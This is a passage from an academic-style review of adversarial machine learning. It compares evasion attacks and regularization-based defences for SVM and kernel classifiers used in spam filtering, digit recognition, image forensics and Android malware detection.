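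Lowering γ for every sample makes the score smoother, but Han and Rubinstein's results in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) contradicted Russu's advice. They attacked RBF SVMs with many values of γ, allowing 30 gradient steps per sample. When they tried to pass off a handwritten "3" as a "4", the attack always succeeded at γ = 0.01 but only 5.3% of the time at γ = 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered digits was above 99% in both cases. On a spam data set, the success rate for disguising spam fell from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 13.3% at γ = 100, again with little change in accuracy.

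A classifier can resist such an attack because the boundary is far away or because the slope is too small to follow. Suppose an RBF classifier has one malicious training sample at 0 and one legitimate sample at 2 on a line, with equal and opposite coefficients and b = 0. The boundary lies at 1 for every γ, because the two kernel values are equal there. But at the malicious sample, the slope of the score is about 0.07 in magnitude when γ = 1 and about 10⁻¹⁶ when γ = 10. An attack whose steps are proportional to the slope crosses the boundary in the first case and hardly moves in the second.

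Han and Rubinstein explained their results in much the same way and cautioned that they were not claiming a larger γ makes a classifier robust. They also built an attack that works better when scores are flat. It follows the gradient of the ratio between the scores of the sample's current class and the runner-up, because this ratio can change quickly even where both scores are tiny. Against SVMs trained on all ten digits with γ = 0.5, the new attack raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%, with about the same average change to the image. On a second set of digits, it succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary attack.

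On the first set of digits, then, most of the apparent security came from a gradient too flat for the attack to follow. The ratio attack can't be used to check a spam filter for this problem, because with two classes one score is the negative of the other and their ratio is always −1. A designer can instead move a malicious sample step by step towards a legitimate one and note where the label changes, which requires no gradients. The distance from the original sample to that point is an upper limit on the smallest change the attacker needs.

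In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that kernel classifiers resisted attacks better on several image data sets when the kernel was less smooth or its values fell off faster with distance, which for an RBF kernel means a larger γ. They checked for misleading gradients with a second attack, SPSA, which uses only the classifier's outputs and estimates the gradient by making small random changes to all the pixels. They found a problem in an approximate version of the Laplacian classifier, but not in the standard kernel classifiers.

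This is better evidence than the 2017 success rates, but SPSA also depends on local differences in the score and can fail where the score is flat. One result in particular needs a test that doesn't depend on these differences. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 40 of 255 grey levels, a classifier with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel and logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, while an SVM with the same type of kernel kept 16.2%. For now, designers can't safely adopt either a high or a low γ as a rule.

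### Image forensics and deep networks

Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) applied the 1.5C design outside spam and malware. *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection* used it to detect whether somebody had resized an image, enhanced its contrast or smoothed it with a median filter. Untouched images were the legitimate class. The features were 686 statistics on how neighbouring pixels differ, and all four classifiers were SVMs.

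Barni and colleagues tested the system against attackers with perfect knowledge. It was harder to evade than a two-class SVM on all three tasks, with a negligible loss of accuracy on images that had not been attacked. One drawback is that they found the one-class SVMs difficult to train. Their work, done by a separate group at the University of Siena, confirmed the 2015 result on a very different kind of data.

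The Cagliari group also applied enclosure to deep networks, using it to decide when to refuse to classify an input. An earlier defence, neural rejection, placed an RBF SVM on the output of a network's last layer and rejected any image whose best class score was too low. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) extended this to several layers. The method uses an RBF SVM for each chosen layer and another for their combined scores, much as the 1.5C combiner works on the scores of its three classifiers. It can be added to an existing network and trained without simulated attacks.

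They tested it on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with the threshold set to reject 10% of unaltered images. Their attack took the defence into account by lowering the score of the true class while raising that of the highest-scoring wrong class, which moves the image away from the region where the system rejects everything. Under attack, both rejection methods did better than the undefended network, and the multilayer version did slightly better than the older one. Without an attack, the undefended network was slightly more accurate because it rejected nothing.

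With larger changes, both defences failed. Sotgiu and colleagues explain that the network's internal features of an altered image become indistinguishable from those of genuine images of the wrong class. The altered image then lies inside the enclosed region, so tightening the boundary to exclude it would also exclude genuine images. In his thesis, Russu had attributed the fault to the classifier if an attacker can succeed by moving far from all the data, and to the features if malicious and legitimate samples end up with the same feature values.

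### Training kernels against attacks

Another approach is adversarial training, which fits the classifier to the worst change an attacker could make to each training sample. With a kernel classifier, even finding that worst change is hard, because the score rises and falls as the input changes.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the problem by letting the attacker change a sample's representation in the kernel's feature space instead of the input. They can then find the worst case exactly and train by repeatedly solving a standard regression problem. They report good performance with and without attacks.

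It is difficult to relate such changes to what an attacker can really do, a problem Russu had raised about earlier work of this kind. Misspelling one word changes an email's similarity to almost every training email, so a sparse change to the input can become a dense one in the kernel's space. Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which their problem is a relaxation of the original one, but a designer would still have to work out which changes to an email or file it covers.

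Yadav and colleagues keep the attack in the input space and approximate it. For a small change, the worst increase in the loss depends on the slope of the score, so for a two-class problem they minimize

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ)) + Lε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖_q + (λ/2)‖f‖²

Here f is the classifier's score, ℓᵢ is the loss on sample i and L is the steepest slope of that loss. ε is the attacker's budget, and the subscript q marks the dual of the norm that measures her changes. The last term is the usual penalty on complicated functions. Training this way made their Gaussian classifiers more robust, though on one set of clothing images the resulting classifier was the least accurate of all the models on unaltered data.

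Flattening the score around the training samples also makes it harder for a gradient attack to find evasive samples, so these gains need the same gradient-free check as a large γ. The method also requires a kernel that is smooth everywhere. This excludes the Laplacian kernel, which Russu recommended for defending against sparse attacks, because it has a kink wherever two samples share a feature value. With a smooth kernel, the formula for a sparse attack penalizes the steepest slope along any single feature, which for a linear classifier is its largest absolute weight.

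## Matching the regularizer to the attack, from 2016

In their 2016 secure kernel paper, Russu and colleagues' main advice for linear classifiers was also to penalize the largest absolute weight. They wanted classifiers that were harder to evade but took no more computation than ordinary ones, unlike the game-theoretic and worst-case methods of the previous decade. The designer of a linear filter only has to replace the regularizer, and the right choice depends on whether the attacker's changes are sparse or dense.

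### Two limits on the score drop

When an attacker changes x into x′, the bias of a linear classifier cancels out and the score drop is

Δg = w·(x − x′) = w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + … + w_d(x_d − x′_d)

No weight exceeds ‖w‖∞ in absolute value, so each unit of change lowers the score by at most that much. Adding up over the features gives

Δg ≤ ‖w‖∞ · ‖x − x′‖₁

A sparse attacker reaches this limit by spending her whole budget on the heaviest feature. For straight-line distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

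Δg ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖x − x′‖₂

A dense attacker reaches this limit by moving x directly against w, which changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Russu therefore recommends penalizing the ℓ∞ norm of the weights against sparse attacks and the ℓ2 norm against dense ones. Each penalty uses the dual of the norm that measures the attacker's changes, since the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞ and ℓ2 is its own dual.

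To reach the boundary, the attacker has to lower the score by g(x), which takes a change of at least g(x)/‖w‖∞ in ℓ1 distance or g(x)/‖w‖₂ in ℓ2 distance. Suppose two filters both give a sample a score of 3:

| Weights | Smallest ℓ1 change | Smallest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 3/2 = 1.5 | 3/3.46 = 0.87 |

The even filter is harder to evade with a sparse attack and easier to evade with a dense one. The old rule of thumb about even weights did not distinguish between the two kinds of attack. The formula also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that evenness alone is a poor guide to how hard a classifier is to evade, since that also depends on the score g(x).

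The ℓ1 limit is exact only if the attacker can change one feature as much as she likes. A word is either in an email or not, so after misspelling the word with the largest weight, the spammer has to move on to the next. With k changes, she can lower the score by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. If the weights are (5, 1, 1, 1), three changes lower the score by at most 7, while the ℓ1 limit is 15. An ℓ∞ penalty therefore prepares a spam filter for a somewhat stronger attacker than the real one. The PDF attacker is weaker in a different way, because she can only add keywords and so only the negative weights help her.

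The resulting classifier, the infinity-norm SVM, minimizes

‖w‖∞ + Σᵢ cᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

where cᵢ is the cost of errors on sample i, which can differ between the two classes. Shrinking all the weights and the bias together would not make evasion harder, but the hinge loss prevents this from being a cheap way to lower the penalty, since a training sample adds to the loss unless its score is at least 1 in size. A malicious sample that meets this condition is at least 1/‖w‖∞ from the boundary in ℓ1 distance. The infinity-norm SVM therefore seeks a wide margin in the distance that matters to a spammer, just as the ordinary SVM does in straight-line distance. It also needs only linear programming, which is simpler than the quadratic programming behind the ordinary SVM.

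### Regularization as protection against noise

The group found further support in a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. The theorem concerns a classifier with no regularizer, trained on data that an adversary disturbs. She moves each training sample xᵢ by some δᵢ, but the sizes of all the moves may add up to no more than c. The classifier minimizes its hinge loss under the worst disturbance she can choose:

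min over w, b of max over δ₁, …, δₙ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

If no linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, this problem is equivalent to an ordinary regularized one:

min over w, b of c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

Here ‖w‖* is the dual of the norm that measures the moves. An ℓ2 disturbance gives the standard SVM, except that the SVM squares the norm, which changes the trade-off constant. An ℓ1 disturbance gives the infinity-norm SVM.

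The proof uses the fact that moving a sample by a distance r raises its loss by at most r‖w‖*, so the whole budget c can add at most c‖w‖*. When the data are not separable, every classifier misclassifies at least one sample. The adversary can always reach the maximum by using the whole budget on one such sample, because its loss is already on the rising part of the hinge.

A spammer is not bound by a shared budget. She can spend a full budget ε on every email she sends, while legitimate senders change nothing. The worst-case training loss for this attacker is

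Σ over malicious samples of max(0, 1 − g(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖*) + Σ over legitimate samples of max(0, 1 + g(xᵢ))

The dual norm is now inside the hinge loss. Suppose the heaviest weight is 2 and the spammer may change one word, so ε‖w‖∞ = 2. A spam email with a score of 5 adds nothing to the loss, because its score stays at 3 or above after the attack. A spam email with a score of 1.5 would add nothing in ordinary training, but here it adds 1.5. The infinity-norm SVM penalizes the heavy weight equally no matter how many emails are within the spammer's reach.

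Xu and colleagues considered the version with a separate budget for each sample too conservative. Covering it with a plain regularizer could require multiplying the regularization constant by the number of training samples. But they were thinking of noise, which rarely changes every sample in the most damaging way at once, whereas a spammer who knows the filter can come close to doing so.

The theorem therefore supports the choice of norm more than the strength of the penalty. The same dual norm appears in both problems, and a regularizer with a large enough constant puts an upper limit on the spammer's version of the loss. The theorem does not give that constant, which depends on how many samples she can reach. For sparse attacks, a designer could also minimize the spammer's version directly, because that is also a linear program.

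Russu describes the theorem's other conditions, including the condition that the data are not separable, as mild and easy to verify. But data with many features and few samples often are separable, and the regularizer then gives only an upper limit on the worst-case loss. Xu and colleagues point out that data are always separable in the feature space of an RBF kernel. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can move a sample equally far in opposite directions, which the PDF attacker cannot do.

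### Tests on digits and spam

Russu compared the two SVMs on spam and on handwritten digits, with "9" as the malicious class and "8" as the legitimate one. He used 5,000 emails and 1,000 images, trained on half of each set and averaged the results over five runs. He chose the settings by balancing detection on untouched data against detection under simulated attacks, always at a 1% false-positive rate.

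The infinity-norm SVM was much harder to evade with sparse attacks on both data sets. He also tried dense attacks on the digits, and the ordinary SVM withstood those better.

One image of a "9" shows the reversal. Russu limited the sparse attack to an ℓ1 distance of 3,000, enough to turn about twelve of the 784 pixels from black to white. It evaded the ordinary SVM, lowering its score to −0.216, but the infinity-norm SVM still gave the image +0.112. The dense attack was limited to an ℓ2 distance of 250, or about nine grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. It evaded the infinity-norm SVM, with a score of −0.163, but left the ordinary SVM's score at +0.213. Only the signs are comparable, because the two classifiers' scores may be on different scales.

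Russu also tried unequal error costs, following a result by Katsumata and Takeda that relates the cost of an error on a sample to the amount of noise the designer assumes for it. Since attackers alter only malicious samples, treating the classes differently seemed natural. Unequal costs move the boundary away from the malicious samples, but can also increase false positives. With the false positive rate held at 1%, they helped only slightly, whereas they made a clear difference in his results with Laplacian kernels.

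These experiments come close to the group's aim of making classifiers secure without extra computation. Tuning requires simulated attacks, but simulating one against a linear spam filter takes little more than sorting the weights. The same kind of tuning was much slower for the kernel classifiers.

### Trading some security for a smaller classifier

The infinity-norm SVM tends to give every feature a weight, which takes memory and computing time. This can be a problem on a phone or an embedded device. Demontis and colleagues proposed a compromise, the octagonal regularizer:

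(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

The ℓ1 part sets many weights to exactly zero, the ℓ∞ part evens out the others, and ρ, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between the two parts. With two features, the weight vectors with the same penalty form an octagon.

Russu's thesis compares five regularizers on spam and on PDFs containing JavaScript, with 500 training samples in each case. The elastic net, one of the five, combines an ℓ1 penalty with a squared ℓ2 penalty. The table shows the percentage of weights equal to zero and the weight evenness, also as a percentage, using Demontis and colleagues' simpler version of the measure.

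| Regularizer | Zero weights, PDF | Evenness, PDF | Zero weights, spam | Evenness, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (ordinary SVM) | 0 | 47 | 0 | 37 |
| ℓ∞ | 0 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| ℓ1 | 91 | 2 | 86 | 4 |
| Elastic net | 55 | 13 | 67 | 6 |
| Octagonal | 69 | 29 | 12 | 88 |

The infinity-norm SVM was the hardest to evade. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure and used fewer than a third of the weights for PDFs, but it dropped only 12% of them for spam.

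The tuning may explain much of this contrast. Russu chose the settings that maximized a weighted sum of accuracy, evenness and sparsity, and he gave evenness twice as much weight for spam as for PDFs. The octagonal regularizer allows a range of compromises, so the designer still has to decide how much security to give up for a smaller classifier.

At an evenness of 100%, a filter whose features are words counts the words typical of spam and subtracts the number of words typical of ordinary mail. Weak clues then get the same weight as strong ones, which may make the filter somewhat less accurate on mail that no attacker has altered.

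The PDF figures also show that more even weights don't always make a classifier more secure. The ordinary SVM had more even weights than the octagonal one (47% against 29%) but was easier to evade. Russu explains that the attacker could only increase feature values, while the evenness measure assumes she can change them in either direction.

### The case for ℓ1

Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014), in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, gave the opposite advice. They too assumed a spammer who changes few features so that the message still works as spam, but concluded that ℓ1 regularizers offer the best defence. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, repeated this conclusion after the Cagliari papers appeared. Demontis and colleagues cite the 2014 paper for the distinction between sparse and dense attacks, but do not discuss its advice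 about ℓ1.

The inequality behind the other two bounds pairs the ℓ1 penalty with a very different attacker:

Δg ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖x − x′‖∞

This attacker can change every feature by up to the same amount, which is nearly the opposite of a sparse attack, where only a few features change. An ℓ1 penalty tends to leave a few heavy weights, so a spammer who knows which words have those weights needs to change only those words. In Russu's digit test, a sparse attack with a budget of 2,000 evaded the ℓ1 SVM, but the infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs still detected the altered image.

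The ℓ1 filter looks better if the spammer does not know the weights. If the filter uses only 5 of 500 words and she changes 10 of the 500 at random, she will miss all five about 90% of the time. This advantage depends on her knowing very little, because a spammer who trains a surrogate filter would do far better than one who changes words at random.

It may also matter whether the classifier can respond to the attacker. In Russu's analysis, she sees a finished classifier and can change her data only up to a fixed limit. Yin and colleagues model a game in which her gain is reduced in proportion to the size of her attack. Two members of the same group, Liu and Chawla, had earlier sought an equilibrium between the classifier's weights and the attacker's changes to the data in *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (2010). In a game like this, the classifier can adapt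 to her changes, and an ℓ1 penalty could help by dropping words she has already made useless. She may also stop early because further changes would lose her more than they gain.

These differences could make both recommendations reasonable in their own settings. For a filter already in use, facing a spammer who can study it, the argument for ℓ∞ is stronger because it rests on a bound that such an attacker can reach, and the results of the digit and spam tests support it.

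### Bounded weights for Android malware

Demontis, Melis and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). They used Drebin, an Android malware detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin inspects an app without running it and records which items from a long list are present. Some items come from the manifest, the file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Others come from the compiled code, such as web addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. A linear SVM then classifies the app.

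Their version, Sec-SVM, keeps the ordinary SVM objective but limits every weight:

min over w, b of ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)), subject to w_k^lb ≤ w_k ≤ w_k^ub for every feature k

Limiting the weights has much the same effect as adding an ℓ∞ penalty. The team preferred explicit limits because a designer can set them separately for each feature, according to how easily an attacker can change it. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights repeatedly, each time using a small random part of the data. After each step, the algorithm moves any weight that has passed its limit back to that limit, which adds very little computation.

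The data set contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, the team trained the classifiers on 30,000 apps, gave the attacker another 30,000 for her surrogate and tested on the rest. They kept the 10,000 most informative features out of more than a million. They used the same upper and lower limits for all the features and chose these limits by simulating attacks.

The simulated attacker could add any feature, for example by inserting code that never runs. She could remove features only from the code, since deleting a permission from the manifest would break part of the app. With perfect knowledge, she had to change two features to cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, at 1% false positives, and fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, though these figures show a 7.5-fold one. On unaltered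 apps, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the best classifier in the test.

That classifier was an average of 50 SVMs, similar to the group's 2010 ensembles. It detected more than 96% of unaltered malware but was easier to evade than Sec-SVM. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, 1 for the ensemble and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. Averaging evened out the weights somewhat, but limiting them directly, as Sec-SVM does, worked better.

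Sec-SVM also changed the kind of attack that worked best. Against the other two classifiers, the attacker mostly added features typical of benign apps. Tuning had given Sec-SVM a tighter limit on negative weights than on positive ones, so adding such features helped her less and she mostly had to remove suspicious ones. Removing features from a real app is riskier. To hide a call to a system function, she has to encrypt it and decrypt it while the app runs, and a small mistake can make Android close the app.

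The simulation changed feature values directly, so it counted changes without measuring how hard each one would be to make. The team also tested the classifiers on real apps altered with DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises code to protect it from copying. All the classifiers still detected at least 90% of these apps at a 1% false positive rate. This was a much easier test than the targeted attack, because DexGuard's changes were not aimed at any of the classifiers and left most of the manifest intact.

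Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that Sec-SVM may still not perform well enough when the attacker knows the classifier or has a good surrogate. They suggest retraining often and varying the training data to make the attacker's knowledge less reliable. If she can change enough features, the classifier can't distinguish her app from a benign one, whatever its weights. Larger weights on features that are hard to alter might delay this, and Sec-SVM allows them because it can set a separate limit on each feature's weight. But the team think equal limits might be better in practice, because it is difficult to tell which features are hard to alter.
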